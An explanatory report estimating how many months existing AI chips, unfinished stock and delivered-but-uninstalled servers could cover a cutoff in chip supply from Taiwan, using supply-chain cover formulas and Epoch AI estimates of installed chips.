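# How long existing AI chips and unfinished stock could cover a cutoff in chip supply

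## What a chip supply cutoff stops and what remains available

Companies train and run AI models on AI accelerators (AI chips), which are processors built for the arithmetic these models require. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Nvidia and Google design these chips, but other companies manufacture them, mostly in Taiwan. The main manufacturer is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A war, blockade or disaster in Taiwan could therefore interrupt deliveries to almost every AI developer at once.

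A cutoff in chip supply stops additions to the stock of AI chips, but the chips already installed in data centres can keep running. Running a model does not use up a chip, apart from wear and occasional failures. The stock therefore can't be divided by daily consumption to get a number of days, as a country's oil reserves can when it loses its imports. How many months the existing chips could cover depends on what work they have to support.

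The least demanding goal is to keep today's AI services running, with the same chatbots and coding agents and about the same amount of use. The installed chips already do this and could continue until too many of them failed.

Training at today's scale is more demanding. Developers would keep producing new models, each trained with about as much computing as the largest recent ones. In principle this needs no new chips either, but training and services use the same chips, so a developer can meet growing customer demand only by taking chips away from training.

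The third demand, trend growth, is the growth in computing capacity that would have occurred without the cutoff. The shortfall begins almost as soon as deliveries stop. Production of AI computing power was growing more than threefold a year in early 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A fleet of chips that stays the same size soon falls far behind that growth.

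### From wafer to working server

Besides installed chips, the existing supply includes unfinished and undelivered ones. Whether a cutoff takes these away depends on where they physically are. Company accounts mostly record who owns them rather than where they are, and an accelerator often spends part of its life in a different place from its owner.

An AI chip begins as a blank silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimetres across, in a TSMC factory, most likely in Taiwan. Over the following weeks, machines build up the circuits layer by layer. During this time the wafer is part of TSMC's work in process (the accounting category for partly made products) and is not yet on the chip designer's books. The wafer is later cut into dies, each a single rectangle of circuitry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, counts a GPU as part of Nvidia's work in process once Nvidia receives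 the die from TSMC.

One wafer holds dozens of accelerator dies, but not all of them work, so the number of wafers doesn't directly give the number of usable chips. Technicians test the wafer and then cut it into dies. According to Epoch AI, typically 50 to 85% of dies pass at the most advanced manufacturing processes, and larger dies pass less often.

Dies that pass testing either go straight to packaging or wait in a die bank, a store of finished but unpackaged chips. Nvidia and AMD own their banked dies. Google and Amazon work through partners (Broadcom for Google's TPUs, Marvell and Alchip among others for Amazon's Trainium chips), and Epoch AI notes that chips those partners still hold do not appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheets. TSMC also does most of the packaging, so waiting dies are probably in Taiwan too, whoever owns them, although owners could keep a reserve elsewhere.

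The die can do little without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside it and supplies it with data. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names three suppliers: SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and the American company Micron. The memory maker owns each HBM stack until the chip designer buys it, which may happen well before the matching die is ready. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), then joins dies and memory into one accelerator by mounting them side by side on an interposer, a layer that carries the wiring between them. If the packaging fails, the die and the memory attached to it are both scrapped.

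After a final test, the accelerator becomes finished goods, a completed product not yet sold, but it still has to be installed in a server. Nvidia lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products, and it counts server makers and distributors among its direct customers. So Nvidia may already have recorded the sale of a chip that is still at a factory in Asia.

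Much of that assembly takes place in Taiwan. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that data-processing machines made up 33.5% of the island's exports between January and August 2026, though that customs category covers more than AI servers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counts 150 Taiwanese supply partners for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. Taiwanese companies can have factories in other countries, however, and Nvidia describes its supply chain as concentrated in Asia but expanding into the United States and Latin America.

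The finished server ships to the buyer's data centre, in the United States or elsewhere. The buyer is usually a cloud company. The server joins the installed stock only once it has power, cooling and a network connection. According to CNAS, electricity was the most common limit on AI expansion in 2024 and 2025, so some delivered chips may be waiting for power.

### Why Taiwan is the main case

Factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI requires, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). CNAS also gives a figure of roughly 90%, but for TSMC, which has factories abroad as well. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85 to 95% of world capacity for chips of the 5-nanometre generation and newer.

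Taiwan's share of the world's leading-edge chip capacity is only slightly smaller than TSMC's for now. The Economist's *Why Trump’s MAGA AI ambitions will be still tied to Taiwan* cited an estimate that about 3.5% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity would be in America by the end of 2025. If TSMC holds 90% of the world's capacity, and nearly all of its capacity outside America is in Taiwan, then Taiwan has about 87%. Using Epoch AI's range instead of 90% gives 82 to 92%.

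Most of the lower figures in circulation measure something broader. A TrendForce estimate for 2023, published through Business Wire, put Taiwan's share of "advanced" capacity at 68% when the older 16- and 14-nanometre processes were included, and at nearly 80% for 7-nanometre and more advanced processes. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports that TSMC earned 69.9% of all contract chipmaking revenue in 2025.

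For AI accelerators, the share is probably higher than 90%. The leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) all use 3- or 5-nanometre dies from TSMC, and OpenAI chose TSMC for its first in-house chip. Samsung and Intel have comparable processes, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But those products were not AI accelerators, and a designer cannot simply move a finished chip design from one manufacturer to another.

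Packaging is about as concentrated. TSMC provides 90% of the industry's advanced packaging, according to Domino Theory's *Taiwanese packaging ecosystem adjusts to AI boom*. A mid-2025 DIGITIMES forecast suggests less concentration, with 28% of 2026 capacity coming from "CoWoS-like" processes, but it covers a wider set of processes and gives little indication of which could package a chip designed for CoWoS itself. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used around 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 10% of its advanced wafers. AI companies can therefore try to outbid phone makers if wafers run short, but there are hardly any other buyers to outbid for CoWoS capacity.

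The American factories do not yet end this dependence. TSMC's first Arizona plant is running, but as of June many of its chips still had to go back to Asia for packaging, and TSMC planned to have its own packaging plant in Arizona only by 2029 (TrendForce, 2026). On 4 December 2026 TSMC announced a further $100 billion for the Arizona site, which could bring the total to $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. On its October earnings call, it described plans for 13 advanced fabrication and packaging plants there over the coming years and five or six elsewhere (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

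### Export stop and production stop

Taiwan's output could fail in different ways, with very different results for unfinished chips. In an export stop, which a blockade or a government ban would cause, nothing more leaves the island. Chips there may be intact, but outside buyers cannot get them. In a production stop, TSMC starts no new wafers but finishes and ships those it has begun. The table shows what happens to a chip caught at each stage.

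| Where the chip is when the cutoff begins | Usual owner | Usual place | Export stop | Production stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer not yet started | None | None | Never made | Never made |
| Wafer in process | TSMC | Taiwan | Lost to outside buyers | Finished and shipped |
| Tested die, moving or in a die bank | Chip designer or its partner | Taiwan | Lost, unless stored abroad | Packaged and shipped, if HBM is available |
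| HBM not yet attached | Memory maker, then chip designer | South Korea and other memory-making countries, or a packaging plant in Taiwan | Available if outside Taiwan, but with few packaging lines to use it | Attached to a die |
| In CoWoS packaging or final test | Chip designer or its partner | Taiwan | Lost | Completed and shipped |
| Finished accelerator or server in assembly | Chip designer, server maker or buyer | Taiwan, elsewhere in Asia, some in the Americas | Available if outside Taiwan | Available |
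| Delivered server awaiting power | Buyer | Buyer's data centre | Available | Available |
| Installed chip | Buyer | Buyer's data centre | Keeps running | Keeps running |

The two cases differ only in the middle of the table. If production stops, chips already in the pipeline can still reach buyers, so deliveries continue for a while and then dwindle. An export stop immediately limits deliveries to whatever has already left Taiwan. Nvidia's ownership of a half-packaged GPU there does not help a data centre in Texas if no ship or aircraft can carry it out.

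Some items would remain available after an export stop but be of little use. Examples include a stack of memory in a South Korean warehouse and a die made in Arizona, since there may be no place to package it. A die already shipped from Arizona to Taiwan would be lost along with those made there, though the loss may turn out to be only a delay. If TSMC kept working during a blockade, finished chips would pile up and could be shipped together once it ended.

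Real events are unlikely to match either case exactly. The Stimson Center warns of instability in the Taiwan Strait, which suggests an export stop. It also warns of shortages of inputs such as helium. Qatar produced 34% of the world's helium before the war in Iran halted its output. Such a shortage could resemble a production stop if TSMC had enough in reserve to finish the wafers it had begun. If it did not, those wafers would be left unfinished and would be no more useful than they would be under a blockade. An earthquake or a missile strike could ruin wafers and packaging lines while leaving the ports open.

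### Little slack in 2026

Chips were already scarce. CNAS argues that in 2026 chip production overtook electricity as the tightest limit on the growth of AI computing. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. From late 2025 they ran near or above 100%, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output by a quarter, reportedly for lack of CoWoS packaging capacity. By June 2026, CoWoS supply was about 20% short of demand, according to Domino Theory, although DIGITIMES had thought a packaging shortage that year unlikely.

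In April, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, did not expect supply to meet demand before 2027. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported that by October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. In 郑's account of the same call, however, Wei said it was impossible to tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

In this kind of shortage, developers cannot add as much computing capacity as they want. It meant that few buyers had idle machines to fall back on, not that existing services were about to fail. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours in March 2026, while deliveries were still arriving. Without deliveries, supporting any further rise in use would have meant taking capacity from training or reducing other customers' allowances.

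Scarcity also has effects that would help in a cutoff. It keeps old chips in use. CNAS found that the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years before, and Meta said it would run some of its older data centres for longer than planned. Scarcity also gives chip designers a reason to buy parts early. Nvidia says that in periods of growth it may place non-cancellable orders for components ahead of its historical lead times, so it could hold a substantial stock of parts even when finished accelerators ship as fast as they are made.

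## How months of cover are calculated

Manufacturers in other industries have long had to work out how many months a stock of parts would last. Two of their measures, time to survive and time to recover, also work for AI chips with some adjustments.

### Time to survive and time to recover

In 2011, floods in Thailand disrupted a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to stop making one of its most profitable product lines worldwide. Ford later worked with MIT researchers for three years on a model to find other suppliers whose loss would do serious damage. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes the model and its results.

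The model maps the supply chain, and each point on the map is one part or one production step at a particular site. The researchers used Ford's records of which parts each vehicle needs, how much stock each site has and how many vehicles Ford plans to build. They also gave each site a time to recover, which is how long it would need to return to full operation after a disruption. The program removes each site in turn for that length of time and calculates how Ford could lose the least output by moving stock, using other suppliers or idling some plants.

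The recovery times were the least reliable input because many came from suppliers, who tended to be optimistic, knowing that Ford would not accept a long recovery time. The researchers therefore added a measure that does not depend on suppliers' estimates. Time to survive is the longest the company can keep meeting all demand after it loses a site. To find it, the program looks for the longest disruption that causes no lost output.

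Suppose a carmaker builds 1,000 cars a day, each with one sensor. It has 6,000 sensors in stock and can buy 400 a day from a second supplier. If the main supplier fails, the stock shrinks by 600 a day, so the time to survive is 10 days. If the main supplier needs 21 days to recover, the carmaker is short of 600 sensors a day for 11 days and loses 6,600 cars. If the main supplier needs nine days, the carmaker loses none.

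In general, a company is exposed when its time to survive is shorter than the supplier's time to recover. Simchi-Levi states this rule in *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*, a 2015 article that the Conference Board republished from Harvard Business Review. The rule also shows where better information is worth the effort. If a company could survive for a year without a site, it hardly matters whether recovery takes six weeks or eight.

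Of Ford's 4,534 supplier sites, 2,773 could have failed for their full recovery time without reducing the number of vehicles Ford built, while 408 would have had a very high impact. Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week, and a few had more than 50 weeks. The paper disguises Ford's real data, so these numbers are only indicative. Ford's spending at a site did not correlate with the profit it would lose if the site failed. One hidden risk was a cheap sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention.

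Recovery from a cutoff in Taiwan could take much longer than the event that caused it. Purdue's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) reports a finding from Simchi-Levi's work with the car-parts maker Denso that a 10-day interruption at a wafer factory could take six to twelve months to recover from. Three months of cover might therefore be too little even for a production stop of a few weeks. Recovery from an export stop could be quicker if finished chips had been piling up in Taiwan.

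Two of the Ford model's assumptions don't hold for AI chips. The first is that production times are insignificant compared with the length of the disruption, but an AI chip spends many weeks in production. The second is that the company uses up its parts, but installed chips aren't used up. Chips still in production, chips waiting for installation and chips already running therefore each need a separate calculation.

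### Cover with constant and growing shipments

Let F be the computing capacity that manufacturers ship each month when the cutoff begins. Let B, the buffer, be the capacity of all the chips that developers could still receive and install. Both are in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100. If developers want to keep installing F every month, then

months of cover = B / F

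To illustrate with round numbers, if shipments (F) are 1 million H100e a month and the buffer (B) is 3 million, the cover is three months. If some supply (R) continues, for instance from factories outside Taiwan, the buffer shrinks more slowly and the cover is B / (F − R). If R is a tenth of F, the cover rises from three months to 3.3.

To stay on trend, however, developers would need more chips each month than the month before. If shipments had been growing at a continuous monthly rate g, they would have reached F × e^(gt) after t months. Adding these up from the cutoff to month T gives the total that developers would have received:

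F × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

The buffer runs out when this total equals B. Multiplying both sides by g, dividing by F and adding 1 gives

e^(gT) = 1 + gB/F

and taking the natural logarithm gives the cover:

T = ln(1 + gB/F) / g

The formula is familiar from work on mineral reserves. Bartlett (1978) derived it the same way in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* had used it a few years earlier. In that book's example, the known reserves of chromium would last 420 years at a constant rate of use but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year. A more detailed model in the book, in which rising prices led users to economise and switch to other metals, gave 125 years. Chip buyers would presumably economise too. The formula therefore shows how long the buffer could keep growth on trend, and buyers might well make it last longer.

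*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an Epoch AI analysis by Emberson, puts growth for AI chips at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. This gives a monthly growth rate g of ln(3.3)/12, or 0.0995. For a buffer worth three months of current shipments, gB/F is 0.2985, so the buffer lasts ln(1.2985)/0.0995, or 2.6 months.

Strictly, the formula needs the growth rate of shipments, but Emberson's figure is for total capacity. The two rates are the same only if growth has been steady for a long time. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly than total capacity, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The table gives the cover at both rates.

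| Buffer, in months of current shipments | Cover with constant shipments | Cover with growth of 2.5 times a year | Cover with growth of 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 months | 1.0 months | 1.0 months |
| 3 | 3.0 months | 2.7 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 | 6.0 months | 4.9 months | 4.7 months |
| 12 | 12.0 months | 8.5 months | 7.9 months |

For a buffer of a few months, the assumed growth rate hardly affects how long the stock lasts. An error in the size of the buffer matters far more, because six months of stock lasts nearly twice as long as three.

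### How far the existing chips fall behind the trend

If the installed stock grows 3.3 times a year, it grows by a factor of e^0.0995, or 1.105, each month, so a month of normal deliveries adds about 10%. A buffer of three months of current shipments therefore equals about 30% of the installed stock. If developers could install the whole buffer on the first day, they would be 30% above the trend, which would reach that level after ln(1.3) / 0.0995 = 2.6 months, the same result as before.

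With no buffer at all, the installed stock would have 55% of its trend capacity after six months and 30% after a year.

Developers could also get more out of the chips they have, for example by using more efficient software or leaving fewer chips idle. If they raise useful output by a factor m, they cover ln(m) / g months of trend growth. A doubling covers 0.693 / 0.0995, or about seven months, and covering the next seven would require another doubling. At the slower growth rate of 2.5 times a year, each doubling covers about nine months.

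The two kinds of cover can be added together. Combined, a doubling of output and the three-month buffer multiply useful capacity by 2.6, which covers about 9.6 months.

Developers also improve their software in normal times, so only improvements they would not otherwise have made offset the missing chips. New chips can also bring more than raw speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If capacity would otherwise have grown 4.6 times a year, a doubling covers only about five and a half months.

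### Installed chips that fail or retire

Keeping today's services running, or training at today's scale, needs no growth. What limits the cover here is the loss of installed chips. If a constant share r of an installed stock S fails or retires each month, then after t months

remaining stock = S × e^(−rt)

and the stock falls to a required level D after

T = ln(S/D) / r

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the remaining chips drop out each month and that developers could manage with 80% of today's capacity. They would reach that point after ln(1.25) / 0.01, or about 22 months. A constant rate may underestimate losses in later years, because the stock would age without new chips and older machines tend to fail more often.

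Developers can delay the decline in installed chips by keeping the buffer for replacements. If a fraction r of the installed stock S is lost each month, they need rS new chips a month to keep the stock constant, so a buffer of B chips lasts B / (rS) months. With a buffer of 30% of the installed stock and losses of 1% a month, that is 30 months. The same buffer would sustain trend growth for only 2.6 months.

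Growing use of AI services shortens the cover. If services initially need capacity D and their needs grow at a monthly rate h, while the installed stock S shrinks at a monthly rate r, services take up all the remaining chips after ln(S/D) / (r + h) months. For example, if services start out using half of the chips, their needs grow by 5% a month, and 1% of chips drop out each month, they would occupy every remaining chip after about a year. The capacity left for training would shrink from the first month.

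Nobody would know at the start how long the cutoff would last, so it would be hard to decide how to use the buffer. Installing everything at once is best in a short cutoff, but it leaves no spares for a long one. Simchi-Levi and colleagues had the same difficulty at Ford, where the best plan for one length of disruption could be a poor one for another. Their procedure first finds the plans that lose least in the longest disruption considered. Among those, it keeps the plans that do best in the next longest, and so on. A developer following this procedure would keep more spares than one who expected deliveries to resume soon.

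### Chips still in production

In a production stop, the wafers in process add to the buffer. Outsiders rarely know how many a factory has, but they may know how long production takes. Little's law, a theorem about queues, connects the two:

items in process = output rate × production time

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) illustrates the law with a semiconductor factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in process on average. A wafer therefore spends 45 days in the factory on average.

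A wafer adds one "wafer-day" for each day it spends in the factory. A factory that holds a steady 45,000 wafers therefore accumulates 45,000 wafer-days each day. If it takes in 1,000 wafers a day, each must contribute 45 wafer-days on average, so wafers spend an average of 45 days there.

If this factory started no new wafers but otherwise worked as usual, it would deliver 1,000 a day for another 45 days and then nothing. So at constant output, the wafers in process provide cover for as long as a wafer takes to make, and there is no need to count them. If exports stop, they provide no cover to buyers abroad, however many wafers are in process.

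Little and Graves note that Little's law requires the quantity in process to be about the same at the end of the period as at the beginning. AI chip production does not meet that condition because output is growing. Suppose production takes three months and the computing capacity of the chips started each month has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. The factory then has about 3.5 months of current output in process, because it has started more in recent weeks than it did earlier. Dividing the quantity in process by output would overstate the production time by about half a month.

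The extra half month is correct for calculating cover, however. The factory started those wafers in growing numbers, so it will finish them in growing numbers. Deliveries would therefore stay on trend for exactly the three months that production takes.

The calculation also works only if everything that enters the factory eventually leaves as output. Defective dies never do, so the output rate has to be the rate of good chips. Stock that nobody wants causes a similar problem. Little and Graves imagine a shop that always has 100 dolls and sells two a week, which suggests that a doll waits 50 weeks for a buyer. But one in ten of the dolls delivered has a mauve hat, and customers almost never buy those. The unsold dolls gradually fill the shelves, and the calculation goes wrong. A warehouse with many outdated chips would likewise look better stocked than it is.

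*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) stresses that the law measures what has happened and does not forecast. The law can show how much was in process when the cutoff began, but the factory could finish it in the usual time only if it still had power, staff and materials.

### Parts count only in complete sets

An accelerator needs dies, HBM and packaging, so a stock of parts can make only as many accelerators as the scarcest part allows. The Ford model includes this rule as a constraint. For each product, it divides the supply of each part by the number needed per unit, and the smallest result limits production.

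If an accelerator design uses two dies and eight stacks of HBM, a company with 100,000 dies and 800,000 stacks has enough dies for 50,000 accelerators and enough memory for 100,000. It can make only 50,000, which leaves 400,000 stacks unused, so buying more memory would not increase output.

The rule also determines how to combine stocks at different stages. Suppose a chip designer has one month's shipments of finished accelerators, enough dies for two more months and enough HBM for five. The total is three months. The finished accelerators add one month because they already contain their dies and memory. The dies and HBM together add only two, because each new accelerator needs both and the dies run out first.

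Parts can be added together only if they are interchangeable. In the Ford model, identical bolts from two suppliers count as one type of part. A Google die cannot replace an Nvidia die, and HBM counts only toward accelerators it fits. Industry-wide totals of dies and memory could therefore be sufficient even if some designers were short of one or the other.

Packaging is different because it is a rate of work, which a company cannot store. If the packaging lines that survive a cutoff can handle a tenth of the previous monthly volume, a two-month stock of complete sets would take 20 months to assemble. The stock would meet only a tenth of the old demand during that time, so calling it two months of cover would be misleading.

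### Errors in counting the buffer

The formulas are only as accurate as the value of B, and most of the evidence for B comes from company accounts. The easiest mistake is to count one chip in two companies' stocks. Suppose a chip designer closes its books at the end of October with an accelerator in stock, then sells it in November to a server maker, which counts its own stock on 31 December. Adding the two reported figures counts the accelerator twice. Adding the chips physically present at a packaging plant to the chips that designers own also causes double counting, since many of them are the same chips. The Ford model avoids the problem by recording stock by site, so that each part is in one place at a time.

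Dollar values distort the calculation because companies generally record stock at what it cost them, while sales figures use the selling price. Suppose an accelerator costs its designer $10,000 and sells for $40,000. A designer with $10 billion of finished accelerators in stock has 1 million of them. A server maker with $10 billion of the same accelerators, bought at the full price, has only 250,000. Together they hold 1.25 million. Adding the dollars first gives $20 billion, which converts to an incorrect total of either 2 million accelerators at the designer's cost or 500,000 at the selling price.

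A similar mistake distorts the months of cover. If the designer sells 500,000 accelerators a month, its stock of 1 million lasts two months. Dividing its $10 billion of stock, measured at cost, by its $20 billion of monthly revenue gives only half a month. It is safer to convert each company's stock into chips before adding the stocks together, or at least to divide stock at cost by the cost of the goods sold. Even then, partly made products need separate treatment, because their recorded cost covers only the work done so far.

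The third mistake is counting purchase commitments as stock. A chip designer's advance orders can be much larger than the stock it owns, but in a cutoff it may receive none of the chips it ordered. A designer with 1 million accelerators in stock and firm orders for another 4 million has a buffer of 1 million. Some of the ordered chips may already exist as wafers in process at the manufacturer. In a production stop, these count as part of the manufacturer's work in process, so adding the commitment would count them twice.

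## Counts of installed chips and of delivered chips not yet running

In a cutoff, developers would rely mostly on chips that designers have already delivered. Nobody takes a census of these chips, and companies seldom say how many they have sold or bought. The fullest public estimates come from two Epoch AI databases. AI Chip Sales estimates how many chips each designer has delivered each quarter since 2022, and AI Chip Owners estimates how many of those went to each buyer.

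Both databases generally count a chip once its designer has delivered it, so their totals include part of the buffer, namely chips still waiting to be assembled into servers or installed. Epoch AI's data gives a reasonably good estimate of the total, but there is much less evidence on how many of those chips are waiting.

### From revenue to chip counts

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing hardware. It splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives said on earnings calls, and divides each part by the model's average price. For example, if Nvidia took in $40 billion in a quarter and 70% of it came from a chip that sells for $35,000, it sold 800,000 of those chips.

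The prices are also estimates, drawn from press reports and analysts. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of its revenue comes from other components. Epoch AI allows for this by using wide price ranges, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for Nvidia's B200 in its usual server system.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a rare check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. The model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so if Huang's rounded figures are right, the model's undercount of Blackwell chips outweighs its overcount of Hopper chips, and it underestimated their combined capacity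 by about 0.9 million H100e, or 7%.

Google does not sell its TPUs widely or say how many it has, so Epoch AI works from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom's AI revenue suggests that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make, adds Broadcom's profit margin of around 60% of the selling price, and divides Google's spending by the resulting price. For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's statement that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", and for Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates.

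Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Past revisions suggest that ranges this wide are necessary. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of Google's TPU capacity by 36%, but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, because it had concluded that Google switched to more powerful models sooner than it first assumed. In March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had inferred the higher figure from the size of Amazon's data centres, then replaced it based on Amazon's own statement. In April Epoch AI found that its ownership data mistakenly included about 1 million H100e, around 5% of the world total.

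These errors went in different directions, so the world total is probably more accurate than the figure for any one designer other than Nvidia. The database also leaves out some chips, such as those Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and those from Intel and Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the missing designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### What an H100e leaves out

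An H100e reflects only peak 8-bit speed, which for the H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. These speeds are manufacturers' specifications, and real performance also depends on software, memory and the network between chips.

Memory is the clearest omission from H100e figures. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, and both count as about 2.5. A developer running a large model may get considerably more work from the chip with more memory. H100e figures therefore tend to understate how useful newer chips are, which fits Li's finding that the capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing capacity.

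This makes the loss from a cutoff look smaller than it is, because the missing deliveries would all be of the newest chips, while the installed stock includes older ones with less memory.

### How large the stock is

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, based on Nvidia's sales up to October 2025. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave a total of roughly 20 million for the end of 2025, which included another quarter of deliveries and the revisions to the counts of Google's and Amazon's chips. The total about tripled during 2025.

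For the longer trend, Emberson reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI describes this as growth in total capacity but fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter, so it can also be used for growth in shipments. However, You's figure of 2.5 times a year since 2024 describes recent shipments better.

The table shows approximate totals by designer at the end of 2025, calculated from Epoch AI's figures. It omits the Chinese designer Cambricon, which is also in the database and would add less than 0.1 million.

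| Designer | Delivered by end of 2025, million H100e | Share of total | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over 13 | About 65% | Reported revenue, estimated prices |
| Google | 3.7 | About 19% | Broadcom's revenue, estimated production costs |
| AMD | 1.2 | About 6% | Partly reported revenue, estimated prices |
| Amazon | 1.0 | About 5% | Amazon's statement about Trainium2 |
| Huawei | 0.7 | About 4% | Outside analysts' estimates |

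Most of this capacity is very new. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in volume at the end of 2024, and by late October 2025 it had sold about 2.5 million of them, equal to 6.4 million H100e. Its sales of the H100 and H200 came to about 4.3 million chips, equal to 4.3 million H100e. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip until 2022, and its Chinese version added only 0.3 million H100e in sales from the start of 2022. Google's TPU v6e, which entered production in the second half of 2024, made up about two-thirds of the TPU capacity delivered by early November 2025.

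Nobody has published a count of the whole world's chips for 2026, so the present total must be extrapolated. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, corrected for the Trainium2 error and extended with the fourth-quarter shipments in Voronoi's *Ranked*, put 2025 deliveries at about 13.7 million H100e. If 2026 deliveries were 2.5 times as high as in 2025, they would be about 34 million for the year and 30 million by early December. The cumulative total delivered would then be about 50 million H100e.

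That estimate could easily be off by 10 million. In May, Epoch AI estimated from the cloud companies' spending plans that total capacity might grow two- to threefold in 2026, which implies 40 to 60 million at the end of the year. CNAS's figure of more than threefold growth in production early in the year suggests a total in the upper half of that range, but the packaging shortage that followed suggests a lower one.

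### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had the most, about 5 million H100e, including almost 4 million from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An article reposted on longform.social gives Epoch AI's figures for the other four as just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips.

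The split among these companies is less certain than the total. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue but does not say how much each one buys. Epoch AI bases each company's share on analysts' estimates and adjusts it to fit what the company spends on equipment.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so in a cutoff a handful of cloud companies would decide how to use most of the delivered chips, including those not yet installed. The database leaves out the separate stock of chips that Nvidia and other designers have made but not sold.

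### How many delivered chips are waiting

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that server assembly and installation take time after a designer records a sale. In its estimates, Epoch AI assumes that the two stages together usually take about six weeks to six months. If the delay was three months, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those that designers had delivered by the end of September, about 16 million H100e, and another 4 million were waiting. If it was six months, 12 million were running and 8 million were waiting.

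As with wafers in process, delivered chips that are not yet running provide cover for as long as the delay between delivery and operation. If that delay is three months, installing the waiting chips at the usual pace would keep the number of running chips on its trend for another three months.

There is little evidence on the delay between chips' delivery and operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated these figures from an assumed delay and the growth of each company's stock, rather than measuring them. Google's figure is lower because its stock had grown faster, so a larger proportion of its chips were recent deliveries.

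The best direct evidence comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company whose whole business is renting out AI chips. In May 2025 it reported that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning revenue. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". These figures leave out the time its suppliers spent assembling the servers, and a company this specialised may well install chips faster than most.

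Delays can also be much longer temporarily. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 systems waited months after delivery to use them because the server racks overheated. Epoch AI concludes that an unusually small share of delivered chips was running in the first half of that year. It knew of no comparable problem with the GB300, the model that followed.

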